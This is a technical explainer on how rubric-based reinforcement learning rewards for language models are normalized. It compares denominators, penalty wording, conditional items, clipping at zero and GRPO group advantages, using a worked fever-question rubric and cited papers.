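# Normalizing rubric rewards by achievable points when the applicable items vary

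## How a rubric turns a response into a reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as medical advice or legal analysis. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of statements about what a response might contain, each with a weight in points. A second language model, the grader, decides which statements are true of the response. A formula turns those verdicts into a single number, the reward, and the training algorithm makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

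To compute the reward, designers add up the points a response earns and divide by the points it could have achieved. They divide because prompts differ in how many points a response can earn, and some items apply only under a condition, such as when the response recommends a medicine. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which points count as achievable for a given response. Training algorithms such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) then rescale the rewards again, which cancels some of the designer's choices but not others.

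### Where rubric rewards come from

Reinforcement learning has improved language models most in fields that have an automatic verifier, such as a compiler for code or an answer checker for mathematics. Written criteria offer a way to extend it to other fields. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI (2022), which used a fixed list of principles to guide a model's feedback, and to Rule Based Rewards (2024), which turned natural-language rules directly into rewards for safety training.

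In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues introduced rubrics written separately for each prompt to this kind of training. They had language models use reference answers to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. They then graded responses against the rubrics and used the resulting grades to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In their basic formula, the reward is the total weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight of all items. A mathematics problem with one right answer is the special case where the rubric has a single item of weight 1.

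Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, a model trained this way beat one trained on rubric-free ratings by up to 31% in relative terms. They describe the fixed weighted sum as easier to control and interpret, but sometimes brittle. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that the weighted sum is still the most common way to combine verdicts. The normalization questions arise with this method.

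### Items, weights and verdicts

A rubric item, also called a criterion, should check one thing. The instructions for rubric writers in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) give the example of an item that requires a response to name George Washington as the first US president and mention his two terms. Writers should split this item in two, because a yes-or-no verdict can't show that a response met only half of it.

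Each rubric item has a weight that reflects its importance. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), professionals gave each item a whole-number weight from −10 to +10, excluding zero. They first chose a severity level, then a number within it. Weights of 8 to 10 mark requirements the response fails without, 1 to 3 mark optional extras, and −8 to −10 mark errors that make the whole response invalid or harmful. An item with a negative weight is a penalty item. For example, one *PRBench* item deducts points if the response discusses a section of the US tax code irrelevant to the question.

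The running example is an invented four-item rubric for grading responses to a parent's question about a child's fever.

| Item | Weight | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | The response answers the question correctly |
| 2 | +3 | The response says when to see a doctor |
| 3 | +2 | The response states the maximum dose, if it recommends a medicine |
| 4 | −4 | The response makes a false claim |

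Item 3 is a conditional item that applies only if the response recommends a medicine. Item 4 is a penalty item, so it can only lower the total. When all the items apply, a response can earn at most 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 points.

The grader usually takes the items one at a time. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), the training program calls the grader once per item, and each call returns a yes-or-no field named "present" with a short justification. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, also uses separate calls, so that a good or bad impression on one item is less likely to affect the verdict on another. Its grader can answer MET, UNMET or, rarely, CANNOT_ASSESS.

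Penalty items need a fixed convention for what a verdict means. In *Autorubric*, MET on a penalty item means that the fault is present. A response that mentions a false claim only to warn against it gets UNMET and loses no points. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrased their penalty items positively in training ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that a yes earns points. Either convention works, but mixing them up produces wrong scores. If a grader marked item 4 as satisfied because the response contained no false claim, a perfect answer to the parent would fall from 10 points to 6, while an answer with a false claim would avoid the penalty.

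Verdicts are also noisy. Akyürek and colleagues compared graders with human experts on 101 tasks using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, and 0.589 among the experts themselves. By that measure, a good grader agrees with an expert about as well as a second expert does, but many verdicts are still disputed, and that noise carries over into the reward.

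### Scoring one response

Suppose a response answers the parent's question correctly, recommends a medicine and states its maximum dose. It does not say when to see a doctor, and it contains one false claim. The grader marks items 1, 3 and 4 as present and item 2 as absent. The earned points S are the sum of the weights of the items judged present:

S = 5 + 0 + 2 − 4 = 3

The achievable points Z are 10, and the normalized reward R is the quotient:

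R = S / Z = 3 / 10 = 0.3

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the reward in its training runs by adding up the weights of the items present in a response, including penalties, and dividing by the sum of the positive weights. Other denominators are possible.

A weighted sum discards information about which items a response met. A response that answers the parent correctly and does nothing else earns 5 points, as does one that evades the question but says when to see a doctor and gives a maximum dose. Partly for this reason, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the weighted sum with a statistical model that estimates quality from the whole pattern of verdicts.

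*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes a decline in the appropriateness of a model's answers after rubric training to summing the scores of separate criteria. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, into units that a response had to satisfy jointly recovered a third of the loss. Scoring the list as a whole recovered nearly 40%. More than half of the loss remained in both cases, so the sum is at most part of the explanation. No choice of denominator can fix this kind of fault, because if a correct answer and an evasive one both earn 5 of 10 points, both receive a reward of 0.5.

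### Why raw totals are hard to compare

A ten-item rubric offers 10 points if each item is worth 1 point and 100 if each is worth 10. *PRBench* has 10 to 30 items per prompt, and its limits on weights and item counts would permit both totals. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, also allows up to 10 points per item, and its number of items varies by question. In the two datasets of Rezaei and colleagues, general prompts averaged 10.4 items and expert science prompts averaged 18.0.

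A response that earns 8 of 10 possible points satisfies its rubric better than a response to another prompt that earns 40 of 100, but the second response's raw score is five times as high. An average of raw scores over many prompts would mostly reflect the prompts with rubrics worth more points, and a training curve could rise simply because one batch contained more of those prompts.

Dividing by the available points turns the two scores into 0.8 and 0.4. Gunjal and colleagues normalize so that rewards are comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weight. The normalized reward doesn't reflect difficulty, so 0.8 on four easy items looks the same as 0.8 on thirty hard ones. The paper on heart-focused question answering treats this as a defect and argues that a reward should take the number of criteria into account, since prompts with more criteria are typically harder to evaluate.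 Rao and Callison-Burch limited the variation by training on the subset of an instruction-following dataset with the most uniform rubrics, 4 to 9 items per prompt, even though their reward was already normalized.

### When the applicable items change

So far Z has been a fixed property of the prompt. Conditional items can change that.

Sometimes the prompt determines whether an item applies. If a team grades all health questions with one shared rubric, an item about children's doses applies to the parent's question but not to an adult's question about a sprained ankle. The same items then apply to every response to a given prompt.

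In other cases, whether an item applies depends on the response. One medical rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* concerns a patient with severe acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood. The standard formula gives a bicarbonate dose of 780 mEq (a unit of chemical quantity), while the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq in the first four hours. If a response gives only the full calculated dose, one item with a weight of −1 deducts a point for failing to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection. A response that recommends 150 mEq doesn't meet that condition. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, and the condition may hold for some of them but not others.

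The number of applicable items determines how much each item is worth. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) scores each dimension of a response only on its applicable criteria, each worth 100/n points, where n is the number of applicable criteria. One response had seven applicable criteria. It met one, partially met three for half credit each, and omitted three, so it scored (1 + 1.5) × 100/7 = 35.71 out of 100. With ten applicable criteria and the same credit, it would have scored 25.

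The fever rubric shows the same effect within one prompt. Suppose two responses answer the question correctly, say when to see a doctor, and avoid false claims. One recommends a medicine but omits the maximum dose, while the other recommends no medicine. Each earns 8 points. The first response scores 8/10. The second scores 8/10 if item 3 stays in the denominator even though it doesn't apply, or 8/8 if item 3 is removed.

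### From rewards to advantages

The training algorithm does not use R directly. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, compares each response with others to the same prompt. The model in training writes a group of G responses. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and Rao and Callison-Burch used 8. Each response gets a reward, and GRPO computes its advantage A:

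A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards in the group spread around their mean. Programmers commonly add the small constant ε, which is not in the *DeepSeekMath* formula, to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal. A positive advantage makes a response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable.

All four responses in this group recommend a medicine to the parent, so item 3 applies to each. The first is the one scored above.

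| Items judged present | Earned points S | Reward R | Advantage A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.3 | −1.30 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.56 |
| 1, 2 | 8 | 0.8 | +0.56 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 1.0 | +1.30 |

The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.27, with ε small enough to ignore. Here the standard deviation is calculated by dividing the summed squared differences by G and taking the square root. Some programs divide by G − 1 instead. A worked example in a Hugging Face course does this for eight responses, four right and four wrong, and gets a standard deviation of 0.53 and advantages of ±0.94. Dividing by G would give 0.5 and ±1. The choice rescales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it never changes their order.

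The response that earned half the points has a negative advantage because the others did better on average. If the other three had earned 0.3, its advantage would be positive. *DeepSeekMath* assigns a response's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. Training therefore makes the correct answer and the correct dose in the lowest-scoring response less probable, along with the false claim.

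If all four rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group about which response was better. This is why the first requirement for a rubric reward under GRPO in the paper on heart-focused question answering is that rewards should vary whenever responses differ in quality.

### The order of decisions

A designer who starts from a list of weighted items has five things to settle.

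1. The denominator. For the fever rubric the usual choice is the sum of the positive weights, 10.
2. Clipping. A response that makes a false claim and satisfies nothing else earns −4 points, a reward of −0.4. The designer can keep that value or raise it to zero.
3. Applicability. Someone, or some program, has to judge whether item 3 applies, and whether to judge it from the prompt alone or separately for each response.
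4. The treatment of items that do not apply. This decides between 8/10 and 8/8 for the response that recommends no medicine.
5. Group normalization. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, while some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, omit the division.

A program computes these in a slightly different order because it must determine which items apply before it can divide. Group normalization always comes last and acts on the differences between responses that remain after the earlier choices.

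## Choosing what counts as achievable points

### The standard formula

The standard formula, which gave the fever rubric its Z of 10, is:

R = S / Z, where Z is the sum of the positive weights

Z is the largest total a response can reach, so it includes points from positive items but not penalties, since avoiding a fault earns no points. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how well research agents revise their reports, uses this denominator for the same reason. A response that meets every positive item and commits no fault then scores 1.

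A perfect answer would not score exactly 1 with either of two other denominators that may seem natural. Adding the signed weights gives 5 + 3 + 2 − 4 = 6, so a perfect answer to the parent would score 10/6, or 1.67. Adding the absolute weights gives 14, so the same answer would score 10/14, or 0.71.

The basic formula of Gunjal and colleagues divides by the sum of all weights, including negative ones. This did no harm in their training runs, where even pitfall items had a positive weight (0.9, against 1.0 for essential items). But the bicarbonate rubric in their appendix has positive weights that sum to 22 and a pitfall item at −1, so applying the formula to those weights would give a perfect answer a score of 22/21. The error grows with the size of the penalties. The documentation for *Rubric*, the LLM Data Company's open-source Python library for grading, has an example with weights of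 10, 8 and −15. Dividing by their sum, 3, would give a perfect answer a score of 18/3 = 6.

The standard formula gives that rubric a Z of 18. An answer that meets both positive items but makes the error earns 3 points and scores 0.17.

Penalties still count in S, so the reward can fall below zero, though it can't exceed 1. If P is the total penalty weight, written as a positive number, the lowest possible reward is −P/Z. That is −0.4 for the fever rubric and −0.83 for the library's example. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, uses the same formula and keeps negative scores on the grounds that a wrong answer with added fabrications misleads the user and is worse than an unhelpful one. Other designers clip negative values to zero.

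### Rubrics made only of penalties

The standard formula needs at least one positive item. A rubric that lists only faults has none, so Z is zero and the division fails. Akyürek and colleagues made sure that every *PRBench* rubric has at least one positive item.

Both the *Rubric* library and *Autorubric*, the framework by Rao and Callison-Burch, switch to another formula in this case:

R = 1 + S / P

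With a penalty-only rubric, S is zero or negative, so the reward starts at 1 and falls as faults accumulate. Suppose a checklist for answers about a child's fever takes off 4 points for a false claim, 3 for recommending aspirin and 1 for unexplained jargon, so P is 8. A response whose only fault is recommending aspirin scores 1 − 3/8 = 0.625, and one with all three faults scores 0. A penalty-only rubric is risky as the sole training reward because a blank response scores 1.

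The switch between formulas is abrupt. If the designer adds one positive item to the checklist, +1 for a polite tone, Z becomes 1 and the standard formula applies. A polite response that recommends aspirin then earns 1 − 3 = −2 points and has a reward of −2, which both libraries would clip to zero. Recommending aspirin lowered the reward by 0.375 before the change. Now it lowers the reward by 3, which is three times the difference in reward between an empty response and a perfect one. The same problem occurs in milder form in any rubric where the penalties far outweigh the positive items.

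*Autorubric* can also apply the penalty-only formula by accident, because it chooses the formula after handling items the grader could not assess, which it drops by default. If the grader returned CANNOT_ASSESS for items 1 to 3 of the fever rubric and found no false claim, only item 4 would remain and the response would score 1. If the grader could not assess any item, the score would be 0.

### A penalty or a positive item?

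A rubric writer can word the prohibition in item 4 as a 4-point penalty for making a false claim or as a 4-point reward for avoiding one, as in the pitfall items that Gunjal and colleagues used in training. The positive wording raises the achievable points from 10 to 14 because avoiding a false claim then earns points.

A response that meets only item 1 and makes no false claim scores 5/10 under the penalty wording and 9/14 under the positive wording. With a false claim, it scores 1/10 and 5/14, respectively.

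The two rewards have a simple relation. Let E be the points from the original positive items and V the total weight of the faults a response commits, so that S = E − V. Under the positive wording, the response earns E plus the weight of every fault it avoided, which is P − V. Its total is E + P − V, or S + P. The most it could earn is Z + P. Writing R′ for the reward under the positive wording:

R′ = (S + P) / (Z + P)

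For the fever rubric this is (S + 4)/14.

| Response | S | R (penalty wording) | R′ (positive wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets items 1 to 3, no false claim | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meets item 1, no false claim | 5 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Meets item 1, false claim | 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Empty | 0 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| False claim and nothing else | −4 | −0.40 | 0.00 |

If the same items apply to every response to a prompt, Z and P are the same for all of them. R′ therefore rises whenever S rises, and both rewards rank the responses the same way. Clipping can make the rankings differ, because it would raise the last row of R to zero and tie it with the empty response.

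The distances between responses do change. Substituting S = R × Z gives:

R′ = R × Z/(Z + P) + P/(Z + P)

The positive wording multiplies every gap between rewards by Z/(Z + P), here 10/14. A false claim lowers the reward by 0.40 under the penalty wording and by 0.29 under the positive wording. Whether this difference affects training depends on how the algorithm rescales rewards within a group.

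The positive wording can even change how responses to different prompts rank against each other. Suppose another prompt also has 10 achievable points but 30 points of penalties, and a response to it earns 5 points with no faults. Its R is 0.5 and its R′ is 35/40, or 0.875. A response that earns 8 points on the fever rubric has a higher R, 0.8, but a slightly lower R′, 0.857. The positive wording gives more credit on prompts with more penalties because a response earns points for every fault it avoids.

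R′ is also useful for rubrics that keep their penalties. Akyürek and colleagues propose a "min-normalized" score, which subtracts the lowest possible score for a prompt before scaling. The lowest total is −P and the range is Z + P, so this score is the same as R′. They use it to compare categories of items, because items on legal and financial accuracy naturally have heavier penalties than items on supplemental insight. They also argue that a score should not fall just because an author added more negative items or reworded a positive item as a negative one.

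That is a good argument for using R′ to compare categories, but R′ also has a weakness, because an author can raise it by adding a penalty for a fault that no model ever commits. If that penalty is 10 points, the R′ of the response that meets only item 1 rises from 9/14 (0.64) to 19/24 (0.79), while its R stays at 0.5.

Software for teachers offers the same choice. Moodle's help page *Rubrics* describes a setting for whether grades count from the lowest possible score or from zero. Totara's *Rubric grade calculation*, from a related platform, works through an example of the first option, in which a learner gets 2 and 3 on two criteria with levels worth 1 to 4 points. Subtracting the minimum of 1 from each score and each maximum gives (1 + 2)/(3 + 3) = 0.5, whereas counting from zero would give 5/8. For rubrics with negative points, Moodle advises teachers to count from zero to avoid unexpected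 grades. One such grade might be the 29% that a blank answer gets on the fever rubric when counting from the lowest score.

### Wording and weight in practice

An item's wording can conflict with the sign of its weight, even within one dataset. Gunjal and colleagues told the models writing their medical rubrics to begin pitfall items with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to give them a weight of −1 or −2, so a yes from the grader means the response has the fault. But a chemistry rubric in the same appendix has a pitfall item, weighted −1, under which the answer "must not" apply a rule for ionic compounds to boric acid. An answer that avoids this mistake would get a yes and lose a point.

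Their experiments don't show which wording trains a better model. They compared training with and without pitfall items, and both versions scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. They suggest this is because it is hard for language models to predict another model's mistakes, so the pitfall items those models write may be too vague or irrelevant to matter.

Prohibitions may also often have too little weight. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) argues this about rubrics that list many things an answer should contain and few that it must avoid. Each extra sentence might earn points and an error loses few, so answers become padded and inaccurate. The paper proposes a grading prompt that has the grader reweight each prohibition so that breaking it loses at least as many points as the answer could gain by meeting more of the items the prohibition guards. The new weight can't be lower than the original.

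The fever rubric fails this test. A response that meets only item 1 earns 5 points. One that also gives advice on seeing a doctor and a maximum dose, but makes a false claim, earns 10 − 4 = 6, so it scores higher than the shorter, accurate response. With a penalty of 5 the two would tie, and with a penalty of 6 the accurate response would score one point higher.

Under the penalty wording, raising the penalty from 4 to 6 leaves Z at 10, so item 1 is still worth 0.5. Under the positive wording, the same change raises the denominator from 14 to 16, and item 1 falls from 0.36 to 0.31. The order of responses is the same under both wordings, but the penalty wording lets a designer adjust a prohibition without changing what the other items are worth.

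### MetaRubric's offset

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a training method that revises the wording and weights of its rubric as the model learns. The paper's formula includes both R and R′ as special cases.

Each item in the formula is a requirement with a nonnegative weight w. The verdict m is 1 if the response fulfils the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The reference value b is the verdict the item gets when the thing the grader looks for is absent. For item 1, the grader looks for a correct answer. If there is none, the requirement is unfulfilled, so b = 0. For item 4, the grader looks for a false claim. If there is none, the requirement to avoid one is fulfilled, so b = 1.

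The offset B is the sum of w × b over all items, and the reward is:

R = (sum of w × m − B) / (sum of w − B)

The fever rubric has weights of 5, 3, 2 and 4, which sum to 14, and an offset of 4. A response that meets item 1 and makes no false claim earns 9 points and scores (9 − 4)/(14 − 4) = 0.5. With a false claim, it earns 5 points and scores (5 − 4)/10 = 0.1. These rewards match those under the penalty wording, even though every item has a positive weight, because the offset removes the points a response would get just for containing nothing wrong.

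Setting every b to 0 instead removes the offset, and the same two responses score 9/14 and 5/14, as they do under the positive wording. A designer could also use both settings in one rubric. Avoiding a false claim is a minimum standard and probably shouldn't earn credit. But if the parent asked for an explanation without medical jargon, avoiding jargon is part of the task, and setting b = 0 for that item would reward it. Fan and Yoon set b from the meaning of the item, never from the responses.

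Each item contributes w × (m − b) to the numerator. The method allows partial scores between 0 and 1, so a half-fulfilled item 1 adds 2.5 points and a half-fulfilled item 4 subtracts 2.

The offset must change with the weights. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, an item about using the evidence goes from +6 to +5, while a penalty for overstating it goes from −6 to −8. Suppose these were the only items. A response that ignores the evidence but overstates nothing would get 8 points before the offset is subtracted. Subtracting the new offset of 8 correctly leaves it with 0, whereas subtracting the old offset of 6 would leave it with 2 points it hadn't earned. Fan and Yoon therefore recompute both the offset and the denominator whenever the weights change.

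Their denominator has to be positive, which excludes penalty-only rubrics, where every item has b = 1. Setting b to 0 for every item in such a rubric removes the offset and gives (P − V)/P, which is the same as the two libraries' 1 + S/P.

### Separate maximums for positives and penalties

A designer can also normalize positive points and penalties separately. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* divides the positive points earned by the achievable positive points, and the penalties incurred by the largest possible penalty. For a response that meets only item 1 and makes a false claim, the ratios are 5/10 and 4/4.

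The penalty ratio is 1 because item 4 is the only penalty in the rubric. It would be 1 whether the item took off 1 point or 10, so the ratio does not reflect how serious a false claim is compared with a missing answer. The designer has to restore this information when combining the ratios. Plain subtraction would give 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which puts this response below an empty one at 0, while the standard formula puts it above, at 0.1. Multiplying the penalty ratio by P/Z before subtracting would restore the standard formula exactly, but using a single constant for all prompts can change how responses rank on some of them.

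### What division does across prompts

Dividing by achievable points gives every prompt a maximum reward of 1 and, if there are no penalties, a minimum of 0. However, the value of a point then varies between prompts. An item worth 5 points adds 0.5 to the reward on a prompt with 10 achievable points and 0.05 on a prompt with 100.

Real rubrics vary enough in size for this to matter. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their framework on *ResearcherBench*, a set of 65 questions about AI research whose rubrics have 6 to 21 items, with a core finding worth 3 points. If every other item were worth 2 points, a core finding would be worth 3/13 (0.23) of the achievable points in the shortest rubric and 3/43 (0.07) in the longest.

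Dividing penalties by a prompt's achievable points is reasonable if weights only compare items within one rubric, but it's harder to justify if a weight means the same thing in every rubric. On the *PRBench* scale, −10 marks an error that makes a response invalid or harmful, whatever the question. Such an error lowers the score by 0.2 on a prompt with 50 achievable points, but by only 0.07 on one with 150, where a response with that error could still score 0.93. A designer who wants some errors to give any response a low score needs either a penalty that grows with the achievable points or a separate rule.

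Fixing each category's share of the score gives more control. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark where AI agents build financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria, 36 of which apply only to some tasks. It normalizes the weights within each category, then multiplies them by a fixed category weight. The category weights sum to 100%. One category has seven criteria, two of them conditional, and counts for 7% of the score whether or not those two apply. A criterion's weight can still change when others in its category don't apply, but weight can't move between categories, such as from accuracy to formatting.

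### Averaging over prompts

A benchmark score or a training curve combines results from many prompts, either by averaging the ratio S/Z across prompts or by dividing total earned points by total achievable points. The two methods can rank models differently.

| | Prompt A (Z = 10) | Prompt B (Z = 100) | Mean of ratios | Total earned / total achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 8 points | 40 points | (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.60 | 48/110 = 0.44 |
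| Model Y | 4 points | 60 points | (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.50 | 64/110 = 0.58 |

Model X scores higher on the mean of ratios, and Model Y scores higher on the ratio of sums. The ratio of sums averages the per-prompt ratios, weighted by each prompt's achievable points, so prompt B gets 100/110 of the weight, or 91%. The mean of ratios weights both prompts equally, so 1 point on prompt A counts as much as 10 points on prompt B.

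The two averages differ only if scores tend to be higher or lower on prompts with more points. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared their grader with human graders on four chemistry questions, it was right on 73.4%, 73.7%, 91.6% and 86.2% of verdicts. The mean of these is 81.2%, and pooling all 819 verdicts gives 80.7%. The two figures are close because the questions had similar numbers of verdicts.

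The mean of ratios suits cases where the prompt is the unit of interest. It gives a parent's simple question the same weight as one with a thirty-item rubric. *Beyond Fluency* and *PRBench* average this way, as do Rao and Callison-Burch for *ResearcherBench*. Fan and Yoon do the same when they measure which kinds of items their model fails most often, averaging within each response before averaging across prompts. They note that cases with more criteria or more responses would otherwise dominate.

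The ratio of sums suits cases where the item is the unit of analysis. Grader accuracy is one example, since each verdict is a separate decision. Another is Fan and Yoon's test of how much information a response contains, in which a small model answers multiple-choice questions using only the response. They pool all the questions. In their bank for the hardest HealthBench prompts, 35 of the 1,000 prompts have no questions, so their individual ratios would be 0/0. A set of dental X-ray tasks averages only 1.7 questions per prompt, and one wrong answer can move a prompt's ratio from 1 to 0.

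A training reward has to be calculated for one response at a time, so it can't be a ratio of sums, but dividing every prompt's points by the same constant, the average Z over all prompts, has the same effect. The average Z in the table is 55, so Model X would get rewards of 8/55 and 40/55, with a mean of 0.44. A team that wants longer rubrics to count for more could use this reward, though how much the extra weight affects what the model learns depends on the training algorithm. Logging S and Z alongside R makes it possible to calculate either average later.

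Negative scores can distort a mean of ratios. Suppose nine prompts have 10 achievable points each and a normalized score of 0.8, while a tenth has 5 achievable points and its response scores −10. The tenth ratio is −2, which lowers the mean from 0.8 to 0.52. The ratio of sums is 62/95, or 0.65. The tenth prompt has the most influence on the mean because dividing by a small Z magnifies its penalties, whereas the ratio of sums gives it the least weight.

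## Clipping negative totals at zero

In the last example, nine prompts at 0.8 and a tenth at −2 had a mean of 0.52. Many designers prevent this by raising every negative reward to zero:

R = max(0, S / Z)

The tenth prompt then counts as 0, and the mean is 0.72. The formula needs no upper limit because S can't exceed Z, although programs often include one. The LLM Data Company's library limits each response's score to between 0 and 1 unless the user turns normalization off. The scoring pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), an evaluation of a medical assistant, also limits scores to this range.

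Clipping negative totals at zero keeps scores between 0 and 1, which makes them easy to read as percentages, and limits how far one very bad response can lower an average. Clipping can also help within a training group. Suppose a rubric has 10 achievable points and 30 points of penalties, and four responses earn −30, 6, 8 and 10. Without clipping, the first response makes the standard deviation so large that the responses with 6 and 10 points get advantages of 0.45 and 0.70. With clipping, they get 0 and 1.07, so the gap between them is about four times as large.

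The floor also matters if a later step multiplies the reward. In training, Fan and Yoon clip the normalized reward to between 0 and 1, then multiply it by a factor between 0.5 and 1 that is lower for padded or off-topic responses. Without the floor, this factor would raise a badly padded response from −0.4 to −0.2, while a focused response with the same initial score would stay at −0.4.

### What the floor discards

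Suppose the fever rubric gets a fifth item, which takes off 6 points for recommending aspirin, a medicine that is unsafe for feverish children. Z stays at 10. Four responses form a group:

| Response | S | R, no floor | A, no floor | R, floor | A, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends aspirin and meets no positive item | −6 | −0.6 | −1.39 | 0 | −0.58 |
| States a maximum dose but makes a false claim | −2 | −0.2 | −0.28 | 0 | −0.58 |
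| Only tells the parent to ask a pharmacist | 0 | 0 | +0.28 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Answers correctly and says when to see a doctor, but makes a false claim | 4 | 0.4 | +1.39 | 0.4 | +1.73 |

The floor raises the mean reward from −0.1 to 0.1 and lowers the standard deviation from 0.36 to 0.17. Training still makes the aspirin response less probable, but the harmless response, which had a small positive advantage without the floor, now gets the same negative advantage as the aspirin response.

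A weighted sum already ties responses with equal totals, and clipping at zero also ties responses with different totals if none is positive. Once a total is negative, further faults therefore don't lower the reward, and improvements don't raise it unless they bring the total above zero. If the aspirin response also answered the question correctly, its total would rise from −6 to −1, but its reward would still be 0.

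Some rubrics penalize omissions, so a blank response can score below zero. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a study of how to prepare models for rubric training, reproduces a HealthBench item that deducts 5 points from an answer about neck pain that doesn't advise seeking professional help if symptoms get worse. If a blank response loses those 5 points and the model learns to add only that advice, the total rises from −5 to 0, but the clipped reward stays at 0.

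The floor also favors risky answers, because it removes the penalty for a bad outcome but keeps the reward for a good one. Suppose the model can answer the parent in a bold style that earns 4 points half the time and −6 the other half. The average reward for this style is −0.1 without the floor, below the harmless response's 0, but 0.2 with it. The same happens under GRPO. In a group with one good bold response, one bad bold response and two harmless ones, the advantages of the two bold responses sum to −0.28 without the floor and +1.15 with it.

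### When every total is negative

Suppose the four responses earn −6, −4, −2 and −1 points. With the floor, all four rewards are 0, so all four advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Without the floor, the advantages are −1.43, −0.39, +0.65 and +1.17.

The second outcome may not always be better. A response could earn −1 by answering correctly and recommending aspirin, and training on this group would make that response more probable. But training compares responses within a group, and if a later group includes one that answers correctly without recommending aspirin, it will score 6 points higher. With the floor, the model has to produce a response with a positive total before it can learn anything from the prompt. This probably matters most early in training and on hard prompts.

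*ARBOR* (2026), a method for training search agents, shows the value of distinguishing among failed attempts. When the reward depended only on the final answer, groups in which every attempt failed provided no training signal. Adding rubric scores reduced the number of such groups by 54–61%. Clipping negative totals at zero can have the opposite effect, because a group with different negative totals ends up with identical scores.

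How often a total falls below zero depends partly on how large the penalties are. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of military planning, has ten rubrics whose positive items total 7,196 points and whose penalties total 1,085. A model that met no requirement and made every listed mistake would earn about −0.15 of the achievable points over the whole benchmark. The sixteen models in the main comparison scored between 0.30 and 0.57, so clipping at zero would rarely have changed a result. With the aspirin item, the fever rubric has 10 points of penalties and 10 achievable points, so its lowest reward is −1.

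In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model alternates between answering prompts and writing the rubrics used to grade the answers. For the rubric-writing rewards, the paper reports that 12.19% were at a clipping boundary and that 4.56% of groups had no variation. These figures don't directly measure the problem discussed here, which concerns a different reward.

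The reward for a new rubric depends on how well it separates two stored responses that an earlier rubric had scored. Chen and colleagues divide the new gap between the two scores by the old gap or 0.05, whichever is larger, and clip the result to between −1 and 1. When the old gap is at least 0.05, a new rubric earns 1 if it separates the responses at least as widely as the old one did, and −1 if it reverses their order by at least as much. The reward keeps negative values, so the 12.19% doesn't measure how often a zero floor would take effect.

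Their figures for the answering role are more relevant here. In 24.5% of 32,653 groups, all the answers had the same reward. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of those tied groups and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%, so ties near the bottom affected about half a percent of all groups. But the grader gave each answer one overall score, so there were no negative totals to clip. Ties at the bottom could be much more common with heavy penalties and a zero floor. A team can measure this in its own runs by counting the groups in which no response has a positive total.

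### Where in the calculation to clip

It makes no difference whether a program clips before or after dividing by Z. Because Z is positive,

max(0, S) / Z = max(0, S / Z)

Only the sign of S determines which responses end up at zero, so a designer can't reduce the ties by choosing a different denominator. If Z were 20 instead of 10 in the aspirin example, the best response's reward would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, but the advantages would still be +1.73 for that response and −0.58 for each of the other three.

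The order of clipping and averaging matters. Suppose a model scores −0.6 on one prompt and 0.2 on another. Clipping each response first gives an average of (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1. Averaging first gives −0.2, which clipping then raises to 0. Clipping each response first never gives the lower result, because it raises negative scores to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The difference can be large even when the average is positive. With nine scores of 0.5 and one of −1.5, the average is 0.3, but clipping each response first gives 0.45.

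*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that official HealthBench scoring clips the average, so individual conversations can have negative scores. Akyürek and colleagues do the same for *PRBench*. *InclusionMed* (2026) scores HealthBench Professional by adjusting each grade for response length, averaging a model's 4,200 grades and then clipping the average. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* clips each response's score instead, so its overall scores can be higher than the official ones for the same answers.

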